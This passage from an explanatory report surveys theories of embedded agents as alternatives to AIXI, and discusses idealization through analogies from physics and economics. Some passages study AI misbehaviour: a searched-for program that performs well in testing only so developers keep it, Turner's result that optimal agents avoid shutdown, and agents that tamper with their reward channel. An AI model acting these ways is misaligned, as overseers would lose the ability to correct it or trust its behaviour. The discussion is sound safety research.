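Here $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of strings up to $\tilde l$ bits long, and $\rho$ gives the probability of each way the world might change the string. The utility function $u$ scores the history so far, and the weights $\gamma_t$ set how much each step counts. Without a limit on length, the best initial string might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret $\tilde l$ as the number of bits programmers are prepared to write. After the first step, the agent can grow beyond that length.

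Unlike AIXI's equation, this one maximizes only once, over initial strings, and then averages over what the world does with the chosen string.

Suppose a robot earns 0.5 at each step it spends sorting parcels, and there is an even chance that an anvil will crush it after step 2. A program's value is its expected average reward over ten steps. A program that always sorts has a value of $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.3$. A program that spends the first step moving out of the way and then sorts has a value of 0.45, so the formula selects it if it fits within $\tilde l$ bits. The second program could be a fixed list of movements that contains no representation of anvils, because the prediction that an anvil may fall is in $\rho$.

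Orseau and Ring give a similar example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. The agent is a small square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a pattern inside it, called its "heart", survives. Small moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart is likely to last longest, and protecting the heart may take sophisticated behavior. The agent might drift across the grid or merge with its surroundings, so its boundary may be unclear after a few steps.

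### Who chooses the program

The agent in this definition makes no choices in AIXI's sense, because the world's rules determine everything it does. Orseau and Ring write that only those who define the initial program, such as its programmers, make genuine choices. They add that the programmers are also part of the world, and so are products of its initial conditions.

The formula doesn't describe those programmers realistically, because it requires somebody to evaluate every string of up to $\tilde l$ bits against everything the world might do with it. Nobody inside the world could do that calculation, so the Cartesian separation has moved from the agent to its designer. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, makes this criticism and describes the designer as a kind of superintelligence that thinks about reality from outside.

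### Does the definition assume too little?

Wyeth and Hutter accept that space-time embedding seems to capture all the problems of being part of the world, but it makes so few assumptions that they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence.

Wyeth explains the objection in *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*. He wants a theory's conclusions to hold under arbitrary changes to its definitions, and he wants its agent to learn whatever the definitions leave open. Solomonoff induction does well on both, since predictors with different reference machines converge as data accumulate. But the best string of bits for one world-machine may be meaningless on another, just as a program for one computer may not run on another. A string that is best on average over many possible worlds may not work at all in ours, and then it can't learn to fix the problem.

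An impossibility result in Orseau and Ring supports him. Once the environment can read an agent's code, no agent can eventually do as well as every other agent in every environment. For any agent, there is an environment that recognizes that agent's program and gives it a reward of 0 forever, while giving every other agent 1.

The best answer is that programmers only need a string that works in their own world, where physics determines what machines do. Orseau and Ring allow $\rho$ to include everything people know about that world, so it can supply the missing assumptions. They claim that their equation precisely represents the goal of people trying to build general AI, but admit that we know far too little about $\rho$.

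This answer justifies the equation as a statement of the problem, but also shows why the equation yields so few results. AIXI's definition implies specific behavior, such as when to stop exploring, whereas nearly everything of interest in this equation depends on a $\rho$ that nobody can write down.

### Choosing a design and choosing an action

Wyeth also objects that the equation addresses a different problem from AIXI's. In *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, he distinguishes three problems. Action theory is about what to do, assuming that only the action itself affects the world. Policy theory is about which rule for choosing actions is best when others may know the rule. Agent theory is about what to build, taking into account every physical effect of the thing built.

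The answer to the last question needn't be intelligent. Wyeth writes that if a flood is coming, the best thing to build may be a boat. The answer may also be useless to an existing agent, since people can't rewire their brains to match an ideal design. He recommends starting with action theory and correcting its assumptions where they fail.

On this view, Soares's first game is about design. Rob loses because its designer gave it the wrong program, even though Rob could still be choosing its actions perfectly given that program. The heat game has the same explanation.

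The distinction is harder to maintain for an agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor, because choosing a design is then one of its possible actions. *Embedded Agency* argues that an agent's future self is just another part of its environment, so there is no deep difference between building a successor that shares its goals and keeping its own goals. Wyeth could reply that such an agent can treat the design as an ordinary engineering task. That works for a successor built of separate parts, which AIXI can already represent as an object in its environment, but not for changes to the program that is making the decision.

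### Four problems for an agent inside the world

*Embedded Agency* contrasts two agents. Alexei, who is like AIXI, plays a video game from outside and can hold the entire game in his head. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change, is much smaller than it, and is made of the same material. Demski and Garrabrant feel that they understand Alexei because of AIXI, and they want a theory that explains Emmy equally well. Their complaint is that Emmy has to solve problems that Alexei doesn't have, not that nobody can run AIXI. They divide these problems into four groups.

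The first group concerns decisions. Suppose an agent that knows its own source code can take $5 or $10. It searches for a proof about what each choice would bring, and takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that $5 is better. A proof of the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing" would make that statement true. The agent would take the $5 and get $5, so the first half would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false.

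By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would imply the statement, it can prove the statement itself. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. AIXI can't make this mistake because it never tries to deduce what it will do.

The second group concerns beliefs. Emmy can't store a complete model of a world that contains her, so none of her hypotheses is exactly right. Bayesian learning still guarantees that her predictions will not be much worse overall than those of her best hypothesis. But her confidence may swing between hypotheses forever, and her estimates of causes she can't observe may be badly wrong. Unlike AIXI, she also has to be uncertain about the results of her own calculations.

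The third group, which the survey calls robust delegation, concerns trust in successors. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced an early study by Benja Fallenstein and Soares, which started from Orseau and Ring's framework. They considered a self-modifying agent that regards its future versions as ordinary parts of the world, and found that simple approaches based on formal logic can lead it to put off an important task forever. Suppose the agent has to press a button once, at any time. It reasons that its next version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it can wait. The next version reasons the same way, and so no version ever presses it.

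An agent that demands more justification might require a proof that whatever its successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same logic, Löb's theorem implies that only an inconsistent system can prove this for every statement.

Orseau and Ring avoid such puzzles by using a formula that scores every initial program by its results, rather than requiring the agent to solve them. A program that procrastinates forever gets a low score. An outside designer can use these scores to choose a program, but the formula doesn't explain how the agent should reason about its successor.

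The fourth group concerns conflict within an agent. AIXI has no parts, but a real system may divide its work among subsystems or search for programs that perform well. A house-building agent might create a subsystem that cares only about stairs. A search might find a program that pursues its own goal and performs well in testing only so that its developers will keep it.

The survey identifies what a replacement for AIXI's equation would have to cover but doesn't offer one. It emphasizes that the four groups overlap.

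### Finding oneself in the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a more specific replacement, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in 2021. Kosoy explained its main ideas in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

The "infra-Bayesian" part deals with the problem that none of the agent's hypotheses is exactly right. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst distribution in the set, similar to Wyeth and Hutter's worst-case rule for missing probability.

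Kosoy illustrates the benefit with a sequence whose even-numbered bits follow a pattern and whose odd-numbered bits are a mystery. A Bayesian might assume that the odd bits are fair coin flips. If only a third of them are ones, this mistake can prevent the Bayesian from learning the pattern in the even bits. An infra-Bayesian can adopt a hypothesis that describes the even bits and allows any distribution for the odd ones. If the hypothesis includes the true distribution, the agent gets at least the expected utility it calculated for the worst case.

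The "physicalism" part replaces the boundary between agent and environment. AIXI's hypotheses have to predict its percepts, which the laws of physics alone can't do. A hypothesis also needs what Kosoy calls bridge rules, which translate particles and fields into camera images and may be far more complex than the physics.

Kosoy argues that this distorts the agent's preference for simplicity. Suppose somebody throws a towel over AIXI's camera. AIXI can consider the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever every pixel is black. If the exception adds 10 bits to a program that already generates images, the hypothesis has about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics. A program that described the whole world would have to pick out this one camera to include the same exception. If that took 300 bits, the hypothesis would have less than one part in $10^{90}$ of the weight of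 ordinary physics.

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis describes the world from a bird's-eye view. The agent knows its own source code and works out where in that world the code is running and what inputs it receives there. If the hypothesis is true, the agent should expect to see those inputs. If nothing in the world runs the code, the agent can more or less ignore that world.

So the definition no longer fixes the boundary between agent and environment. Instead, each hypothesis about the world implies where the agent is. A hypothesis can describe a world where an anvil crushes the computer and the code stops running on it, or a world before anybody built the computer. In AIXI, one can't pose the question of how the agent came to exist, because histories begin with the agent's first action.

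The theory also includes logical uncertainty. Kosoy started with an agent that can run programs on a computer, so it learns the results of calculations much as it learns other facts. But the theory doesn't settle Soares's first game. Kosoy told Filan that she had no good solution yet for cases where several agents reason about one another's code, and she expected that physicalism wouldn't be essential to finding one.

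Wyeth, who says he isn't an expert on the theory, sees no reason in principle why it couldn't meet his standards. His main reservation is its pessimism. Always preparing for the worst distribution in a set makes a guarantee possible, but somebody has to choose the set, and an agent with a very broad set may avoid risks worth taking.

### Repair and replacement compared

Researchers have followed up less on the replacements than on the repairs in the AIXI literature. Kosoy said that Orseau and Ring's approach "did not really take off", and Wyeth knows of no algorithm that it inspired. In their 2025 review of embedded versions of AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter left out infra-Bayesian physicalism as too large a departure. The questions in *Embedded Agency* remain open. *Coherent Care*, a more recent essay on decision theory, treats Wyeth's three levels as roughly three different goals for that field.

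Researchers trying to repair AIXI have continued to prove theorems, from the 2025 work on reflective oracles and self-prediction to Kim and Lee's proof of February 2026. Wyeth, a self-described AIXI enthusiast, warns that his preference for repair may involve motivated reasoning, but this difference in output doesn't depend on his opinion.

| Approach | Assumption it drops | What it can prove | What it can't say |
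|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective AIXI | Nothing in the world is as powerful as the agent | The agent gives worlds with similar agents a positive probability | How damage could change the agent's own reasoning |
| Self-predicting agents (Meulemans and colleagues) | The agent's actions need no explanation | Predictions of actions and percepts converge to the truth | How the agent would behave without fixed channels |
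| Space-time embedding (Orseau and Ring) | Something outside the world protects and runs the agent | A best initial program of bounded length exists | How an agent inside the world should learn or choose |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism (Kosoy and Appel) | The agent's place in the world is fixed, and one hypothesis is exactly true | A minimum expected utility, if the truth is in the set | Which action has the highest expected utility under a single probability distribution |

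The existence result in the third row is nearly trivial, because there are only finitely many programs of bounded length. Space-time embedding removes more of AIXI's definition than the other approaches do, and it proves less about the resulting agent. The repairs prove more because they keep the fixed channels, so an agent's predictions can be compared with what it later observes.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism shows that a theory can give up those channels and still offer guarantees, though of a weaker kind. It also treats the agent's source code as fixed, because the agent has to know that code to find itself. A machine that rewrites its code would need a further account of which later programs still count as itself. Orseau and Ring leave the same question open when they ask what part of a computation makes up the agent's identity.

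## The argument for unbounded models, and idealizations in physics

Most of the proposals to repair or replace AIXI still assume far more computing power than any machine could have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who raised the anvil problem, defends this as a deliberate method he calls unbounded analysis, which means working out what a program would do on an impossibly large computer before trying to make it efficient. He argues that if you couldn't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, you are confused about what the work is, and faster computers won't help.

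### Poe, Shannon and chess

Yudkowsky's main example is computer chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Poe correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside it, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculating machine like Charles Babbage's follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from another, because the opponent can choose.

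Claude Shannon explained in a 1950 paper how a program could, in principle, play perfect chess. The program can list every legal move, every reply, and so on until every possible game has ended. This tree of moves is finite if a game ends in a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Working backwards from the final positions, the program can mark each position as a win, a loss or a draw, and then choose the best move. It doesn't need to predict the opponent's moves, because the tree has a branch for every reply.

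Shannon estimated that a machine examining a million lines of play per second would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. He therefore also described a practical version that searches a smaller tree and scores the positions it reaches, for example by counting pieces. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 47 years later, after programmers found several more ideas. But Shannon already knew what to program on an infinitely fast machine, which Poe would not have known.

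Nate Soares made the same argument in a 2015 post for MIRI, and used it to look for unsolved problems. Researchers know roughly how to use a computer the size of Jupiter to get a high score out of an indestructible box by brute force. They would run a bounded version of AIXI. But nobody knows how to program that computer to fill the universe with diamond. The program would have to find carbon atoms inside AIXI's hypotheses, which is the same problem as finding John Smith's health in them, and more computing power wouldn't solve it.

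Soares adds that such a solution is meant to help develop concepts, not to be run. Deep Blue never searched the full tree, and DeepMind wasn't trying to implement AIXI. He also reports that DeepMind's founders cited Shane Legg's thesis on universal intelligence as one of four signs that the time was right to work on general AI. This is evidence that the theory encouraged people, but not that they used its theorems to design anything.

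### Errors that nobody catches

Yudkowsky concedes that a standard pitfall of the method is that conceptual and empirical mistakes are more likely to go uncaught, because nobody can run the code. A programmer with a wrong idea of good chess finds out when the program loses, but AIXI's theorists had no such check. Hutter and Wyeth argued about the anvil for some time before they noticed that they were using different definitions of AIXI. Anyone building a robot would have had to decide early whether its memory should record the actions it chose or the actions its body performed.

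He also warns against simplifying away the confusing part of a problem. For example, someone studying self-improvement might assume that an agent can simulate its successor exactly. The agent would then have to be larger than its successor, so it could only build weaker successors, and the analysis would leave out the case that mattered.

Another mistake is to use a symbol for the confusing part of a problem without explaining that part. For example, one could add a term to AIXI's equation for the value of everything that might happen to the agent's hardware, without saying how to calculate it. The equation would look complete, but nobody could write the program, even for an unlimited computer. A similar complaint applies to the $\rho$ in Orseau and Ring's definition, which nobody can write down.

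Yudkowsky distinguishes unlimited computation from other unrealistic assumptions, such as an impermeable boundary around the agent or an environment that waits for it to think. AIXI makes all of these assumptions, but the chess example justifies only unlimited computation. Shannon's program also runs outside its game, which is harmless because no move on the board can damage the computer.

### Whether the results carry over

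*Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020) defends unbounded models as a form of problem relaxation, which means removing a constraint and using the solution of the easier problem as a guide to the original. Any program that solves a problem on an ordinary computer also solves it on an unlimited one, so removing the limit can't make the problem harder. If nobody can find a solution even then, the problem is probably hard.

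John Maxwell commented that some failures appear only with unlimited computation and might be quirks of one algorithm. johnswentworth agreed that one algorithm's failure doesn't show that a problem is hard. Researchers with unlimited computing power don't have to use Solomonoff induction, and if they can avoid a failure by leaving it out, the problem is easy. By this standard, showing that AIXI would seize its reward channel rules out AIXI as a solution, but leaves open how hard it is to find another.

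The relaxation argument also requires that no other part of the problem becomes harder. Hutter gave AIXI unlimited computing power, but he also wanted it to succeed in every computable environment. No policy does well in both HeavenHell environments, but designers whose robot only has to work in one of them could build in the right first action.

Other critics doubted that the results would matter for real systems. In 2016, the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, had twelve anonymous reviewers assess recent MIRI papers, and Soares (2016) responded in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. One reviewer expected real agents to rely on heuristics and use logic only when it was useful, and doubted that foundational problems in logic were relevant to such agents. The papers were mostly about logic and probability, but the objection also applies to AIXI.

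Soares replied that heuristics probably won't work very well if they approximate something that wouldn't work. This is reasonable when the ideal fails because the task is impossible, but an ideal can also fail because it is exact, and then an approximation might still work. Soares agreed with another reviewer that principled probabilistic reasoning probably wouldn't face the same obstacles as formal proof, and noted that people more or less trust their own reasoning most of the time.

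Yudkowsky's claims for the method were modest. In an email that Soares included with his response, he wrote that any safety technique people could eventually use would probably have a very simple core, and that "complicated aspects will not carry over to real AIs later." He expected most of the benefit to come from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they were unsolved. AIXI's reward channel is a good example. As Yudkowsky pointed out, AIXI was defined exactly, so nobody could reply "I didn't mean that" when critics explained what it would do.

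### Rolling spheres and kinds of idealization

Defenders and theorists of AIXI have compared it to models in physics. The *AIXI* entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia where Yudkowsky published much of his work on AI, calls AIXI "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory". On this view, a perfect sphere is unrealistic, but people who can't picture one rolling won't understand more complicated cases.

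For a solid ball that rolls down a ramp at angle $\theta$ without slipping, the textbook acceleration is

$$a = \tfrac{5}{7}\, g \sin\theta$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. On a 30-degree ramp this is about 3.5 meters per second squared. The formula assumes a perfect sphere and no air. To describe a real ball more accurately, a physicist can add terms for air resistance and for energy lost as the surfaces deform.

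Philosophers call this Galilean idealization. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) traces the account to Ernan McMullin, who described in 1985 how scientists simplify a problem to make it manageable and then gradually put the complications back, a step called de-idealization. According to *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, McMullin's account permits such simplifications as long as scientists can at least in principle replace them later.

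In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg distinguished Galilean idealization from two others. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, argue that each kind has its own justification. AIXI could be an example of any of them:

| Kind | Why scientists accept the distortion | How it would apply to AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Galilean | It makes a problem manageable until they can restore the details | Unlimited computation stands in for efficient methods that people have yet to find |
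| Minimalist | It leaves only the factors that make the main difference | Learning and planning are essential to intelligence, and computing costs are a detail |
| Multiple models | No single model serves every purpose | AIXI covers learning and planning, and other models cover damage or self-modification |

The Galilean interpretation is an unusual fit for AIXI, because physicists normally simplify a problem to make it easier to calculate, while unlimited computation makes AIXI easier to define and prove theorems about but impossible to calculate. The minimalist interpretation works for questions about how evidence should change beliefs. It fails when the time and other resources that computing takes are part of the question, as when an agent has to decide whether to calculate a digit of π before acting. The multiple-models interpretation is the easiest to defend, but it makes AIXI one useful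 model among several instead of the standard for all intelligent agents.

Some philosophers think McMullin's condition is too strict. Luo and Chua discuss Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan's objection that scientists don't start with a complete description of the world and simplify it, so they can't just reverse the steps. Luo and Chua agree that a complete description is unattainable, but they still want scientists to check their idealizations. To find the range in which a model works, they propose comparing it with a somewhat more realistic one, which may contain idealizations of its own.

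### Carnot's limit

Genewein and colleagues instead compare AIXI theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately provide a recipe for a modern combustion engine. They write that the difficulty of turning AIXI theory into practical algorithms is perhaps similar. But thermodynamics does give engineers a limit they can calculate.

In 1824, Sadi Carnot analyzed an ideal engine that has no friction and runs so slowly that it never departs from equilibrium. In modern terms, the fraction of heat that it turns into work is

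$$\eta = 1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

where $T_h$ is the temperature of the heat source and $T_c$ is the temperature of the place where the engine releases its waste heat, both measured from absolute zero. With a source at 600 K and waste heat at 300 K, the limit is 50%. An engine that takes in 1,000 joules of heat can therefore do at most 500 joules of work. If a real engine does 350, its designers know that they can gain at most another 150. They also know that a source at 900 K would raise the limit to about 67%.

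No engine working between the same two temperatures can be more efficient than Carnot's. Suppose an engine working between 600 K and 300 K were 60% efficient. From 1,000 joules of heat, it would do 600 joules of work and release 400 joules to the cold side. That work could run Carnot's engine in reverse, which would take 600 joules from the cold side and deliver 1,200 to the hot side. Together, the two machines would move 200 joules from cold to hot with no other effect, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

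Carnot's engine would be useless in practice, because an infinitely slow engine delivers no power. But its efficiency is the upper limit for every heat engine working between the same two temperatures, and calculating that limit requires only those temperatures.

AIXI's highest possible score on the universal intelligence measure is also an upper limit, but people can't use it the way they use Carnot's limit. Nobody can calculate the score or say how fast estimates approach it. The measure also averages over all computable environments, so a program designed for one game may do better than AIXI at that game, whereas no engine can beat Carnot's limit by specializing.

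The choice of reference machine causes a further problem, because Leike and Hutter showed that a suitable machine gives almost any policy a nearly perfect score. The thermodynamic limit, by contrast, doesn't depend on which absolute temperature scale is used. Temperatures of 300 and 600 kelvin are 540 and 1,080 degrees Rankine, and the limit is 50% on both scales.

Solomonoff's theorem on prediction is a closer parallel to Carnot's limit. For test data from a known program of 1,000 bits, it bounds total squared error at about 347, plus a constant. If a real predictor's total were 2,000 and the constant were small, most of that error would be avoidable in principle. This supports part of Genewein and colleagues' claim that the theory can characterize the greatest possible data efficiency of an intelligent system. But there is no equivalent number for how well an agent can act.

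Genewein and colleagues also list limits on superintelligence that come directly from physics. One is Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at 300 K. These limits resemble Carnot's limit much more than AIXI does, since they apply to every machine and have known values. But Genewein and colleagues caution that these limits are hard to use for predicting whether a superintelligence could do a particular task, such as simulating a human brain.

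The comparison with thermodynamics also leaves out the order of events. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Carnot explained what limited such machines. Hutter defined AIXI before anyone had built a general-purpose AI to compare with it. Soares cites Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, whose theory of computation proved useful once computers arrived, so the theory can come first. Critics reply that Babbage had designed a general-purpose computer a century before Turing.

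### Corrections to the ideal gas law

The ideal gas law describes a gas whose molecules have no size and exert no forces on one another. If $P$ is the pressure, $T$ the temperature, $V_m$ the volume of one mole of gas and $R$ a constant, the law is $PV_m = RT$. No real gas obeys it exactly, but physicists can add corrections:

$$\frac{PV_m}{RT} = 1 + \frac{B}{V_m} + \frac{C}{V_m^2} + \cdots$$

The coefficient $B$ depends on forces between pairs of molecules, and $C$ depends on forces among groups of three. Both vary with temperature, and physicists can measure them.

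For carbon dioxide at 300 K, $B$ is about −120 cubic centimeters per mole. At atmospheric pressure a mole takes up about 24,600 cubic centimeters, so the simple law is off by about 0.5%, and at ten times that pressure it is off by about 5%. At somewhat under 70 atmospheres the gas turns to liquid and the law fails completely. Someone using the law therefore knows when it works, roughly how wrong it is, and what to add for a better answer.

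Nobody has the corresponding correction for AIXI, which would show how an agent's behavior changes as its computing power falls from infinity to a realistic amount. Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force approximations would need very rapidly growing resources to keep making equal gains in intelligence, but this doesn't show how far a given machine is from the limit.

Researchers have had more success in removing AIXI's other assumptions. Reflective oracles allow for other agents as powerful as AIXI, and Wyeth's theorem shows how one version of AIXI would respond when something corrupts its actions. These results meet Luo and Chua's relaxed standard fairly well, since each compares AIXI with a somewhat more realistic model. An oracle is a new idealization, but Luo and Chua's account allows that. However, nobody has estimated the size of the corrections to AIXI. Physicists can ignore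 the correction for a gas when its density is low enough, but nobody can say how weak the other agents must be, or how rare the corruption, for ordinary AIXI to be a good enough model.

### A cow of infinite weight

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thinks some idealizations are worse than inaccurate. He made this point in an online exchange with Alex Turner, who had proved theorems about agents that follow the best possible policy in finite, fully observable environments. The theorems implied that, for most reward functions, such agents do better by avoiding shutdown. Turner took this as a first step towards understanding when real agents would seek power.

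Turner compared his work to calculating how a spherical cow rolls downhill, and portrayed Ngo as objecting that real cows aren't spheres. Turner thought it was better to start with the sphere and then ask which differences mattered. Ngo replied that Turner could model the cow as a sphere only by making its weight infinite. The cow and the bottom of the hill still ended up together in this model, as they would if the cow rolled down, but only because the infinitely heavy cow swallowed the nearby spacetime and the bottom of the hill fell into its event horizon.

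Ngo made the same complaint about AIXI. He described it as brute-force search, which he considers completely different from intelligence even though the two look the same in the infinite limit.

An infinite quantity can be harmless in a model. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom keeps the nucleus at rest, which, as Luo and Chua note, is equivalent to making it infinitely massive. A real hydrogen nucleus has about 1,836 times the mass of an electron, and using this figure changes the energy levels by only about one part in 1,800. The correction shrinks as the nucleus gets heavier. Ngo's cow is different because its gravity grows with its mass, so making it infinitely heavy adds a new effect instead of removing a small one.

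Luo and Chua cite a test by the philosopher John Earman that separates the two cases. An effect isn't genuine if it disappears when scientists remove the idealization. Turner proposed a similar test in his reply to Ngo. Suppose some convoluted series of actions would give an agent godlike powers. Nearly every optimal agent would perform it at once, but real agents would never find it, so the behavior of optimal agents here isn't evidence about real ones. Avoiding shutdown is different, he argued, because even people can see that it helps with most goals, so a capable but imperfect agent could see it too.

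Ngo was not persuaded, because a trained network may learn goals or habits that are unlike the reward function. Turner later agreed with much of this. He wrote that Ngo had been right to call thinking about optimal policies misguided, and that he himself had made a serious error by not listening. He still thinks the theorems have interesting implications for agents that plan with an internal utility function.

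Some predictions about AIXI's reward channel depend on unlimited computation, but others don't. In the earlier example, a robot gains by opening the cabinet and rewiring its reward if more than six steps remain. An agent that pursues reward could work this out from rough estimates, so this prediction doesn't require unlimited computation. Michael Cohen also claimed that a pure maximizer would go on reducing its risk of losing the signal from one in a million to one in ten million. If the robot's future is worth 1,000 points, that reduction is worth 0.0009 points. AIXI would make the effort if it meant giving up anything less than that, but an agent whose estimates are off by even one point couldn't tell whether the effort was worthwhile.

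## Idealizations in economics

Economics is a closer comparison to AIXI than physics is, because many economic models also contain agents that maximize something and can calculate without limit. The economists discussed below weren't writing about AIXI, so the comparisons are this report's.

### Firms that act as if they maximize

Critics of economic theory objected that real managers don't make decisions the way it assumes. Milton Friedman (1953) replied in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts the things it is meant to explain, whether or not its assumptions are true.

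One of Friedman's examples was the formula for falling bodies, $s = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, which describes a fall in a vacuum. Air at sea level presses on every square inch with a force of about 15 pounds, but that number alone doesn't show whether the air matters. The air hardly affects a compact ball dropped from a roof, but it makes the formula useless for a feather. A ball dropped from 30,000 feet also departs noticeably from the formula, although the air is thinner at that height. Friedman concluded that a theory includes a statement of where its formula works, and that people revise that statement with experience.

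Friedman made the same argument about people. An expert billiard player makes shots as if he could solve the equations of motion, and firms behave as if they knew all their costs and calculated the most profitable output. Managers don't do this, but a firm whose habits happen to be profitable will grow, while an unprofitable one will tend to shrink or close. Friedman compared this process to natural selection.

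So his defence depends on selection removing agents that don't behave like maximizers, and on predictions that could be wrong. AIXI has neither, since nobody can build a population of AIXIs and let the worst ones fail. Trained neural networks are more like firms, because training favors whatever earned reward. But selection can only favor behavior that some agent has tried. The parcel robot that never opens the cabinet may look like a reward maximizer in every test of its sorting, although AIXI in its place might open the cabinet.

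Friedman also warned that a hypothesis that works for one purpose may fail for another. The assumption that firms seek profit by any means might correctly predict how an industry sets prices but poorly predict whether a court would find evidence of a conspiracy. Similarly, the assumption that a network maximizes reward may predict that it will do well on familiar tasks but not whether it would tamper with its reward.

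### Bounded rationality

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped found artificial intelligence, proposed replacing the perfectly rational "economic man" with an agent that has only the information and computing capacity of real organisms. He later called this bounded rationality.

A bounded agent can take the first option it finds that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. In his example, a house seller regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Suppose one offer arrives each week, offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and each week of waiting costs $200. A seller who takes the first offer of at least $15,000 waits two weeks on average and nets an average of $17,100. The best rule is to hold out for at least $18,000, which takes five weeks on average and nets an average of $18,000.

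The satisficer loses $900 but doesn't need to know the range of offers. If an optimizing seller wrongly believes that offers go up to $22,000, the same calculation gives her a minimum price of about $19,800. Unless she notices her mistake, she will wait a year on average and net only about $9,400. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes aspirations as adjustable, so a satisficer who keeps getting poor offers lowers her target.

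Chess players also satisfice. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a game allow about $10^{24}$ variations. By looking only for lines that led to clearly winning positions, he reduced the number to fewer than 100 in the two positions he tried.

In his lecture, Simon also replied to Friedman. He pointed out that the falling-body formula works well when air resistance is nearly negligible, so its success doesn't justify wildly wrong assumptions. He rejected the idea that economists could test assumptions about managers only through their effects on whole markets, because researchers could go into firms and watch people make decisions. In Milwaukee in the 1930s, he had studied two officials who shared responsibility for the city's playgrounds. They didn't do what his textbooks suggested, which was to weigh the benefit of another dollar for maintenance against that of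 another dollar for supervising play, because they couldn't measure either benefit.

Market data weren't clear evidence of maximizing either. People usually buy less of a good when its price rises, as maximizers would. But Simon quoted the economist Gary Becker, who had shown that many other decision rules, including irrational ones, lead to the same result, because a higher price changes what people can afford. Market selection doesn't guarantee maximizing, since a firm that faces little competition can survive on any positive profit.

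Some economists tried to accommodate Simon's criticism by treating the cost of searching as another quantity to optimize. Simon objected that the agent would then have to estimate the costs and benefits of further search in a situation already too complicated for it. An agent deciding whether to calculate a digit of π before acting has this problem, because it usually can't know how long the calculation will take. A satisficer could calculate for three steps and then try "right" if it still had no answer, but AIXI's theory provides no way to judge whether three is a sensible limit.

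Simon wrote that people can make a decision problem manageable by finding either the best solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. Neither method is better in general. He and his colleagues used the first method when they helped a company plan its production by assuming that all its costs were quadratic. This made the best plan easy to calculate from average expected sales, but it was only the best plan for a company with quadratic costs. AIXI avoids the choice between the two methods by assuming unlimited computation, but the designers of its approximations have to make it.

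Simon also noted in 1955 that part of a model's environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism". He meant limits such as how fast an animal can run or how much it can compute. AIXI's definition, published 45 years later, leaves out all such limits, although Simon had explained why a model might include them.

### Credible worlds

Many successful economic models make no precise predictions, so they don't fit Friedman's account. In *Credible Worlds*, Sugden (2000) uses two famous examples to ask what we can learn from such models.

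George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market assumes that sellers know the quality of their cars and buyers don't. Every car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its owner, so everyone could gain from trade. But at a price $p$, owners offer only cars that are worth $p$ or less to them. If quality is spread evenly from zero upwards, these cars are worth $p/2$ on average to their owners and $\tfrac{3}{2} \times \tfrac{p}{2} = 0.75p$ to buyers. This is less than $p$ at any positive price, so nobody buys and the market collapses.

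In Thomas Schelling's model, two kinds of coins sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if, for example, fewer than a third of its neighbors are of its own kind. The board becomes sharply segregated even though the rule lets coins stay in mixed areas.

Real cities aren't checkerboards, and people do buy used cars, but Sugden argues that these models describe imaginary worlds that could have been real. In his view, readers infer from them what probably happens in the actual world, much as they might expect a pattern found in several cities to appear in another. The inference is stronger if the result survives changes to the model, and if the assumptions fit together and agree with what people know about causes. He compares a model that assumes perfect rationality in one place and crude rules of thumb in another to a novel in which somebody acts out of character.

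By these standards, some conclusions about AIXI are much more credible than others. The conclusion that an agent may tamper with its inputs holds under many changes to the model. Ring and Orseau found that an agent with no reward signal would also do it, and an agent with only rough estimates could see the benefit of tampering. But whether AIXI would drop an anvil on itself depends on the reference machine and the agent's training. The anvil story also assumes a computer that has unlimited power but that an anvil can crush, and such a machine is hard to imagine.

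Sugden also considers a more modest use of models, which he calls conceptual exploration, in which a theorist studies a model's internal properties without claiming that the world resembles it. Schelling's checkerboard model, for example, disproves the claim that sharp segregation requires strong prejudice. Sugden thinks Akerlof and Schelling were doing more than this, but the description fits Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior well. Their construction refutes a general claim about universal agents, and would do so even if nobody used such a prior.

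### When financing does not matter

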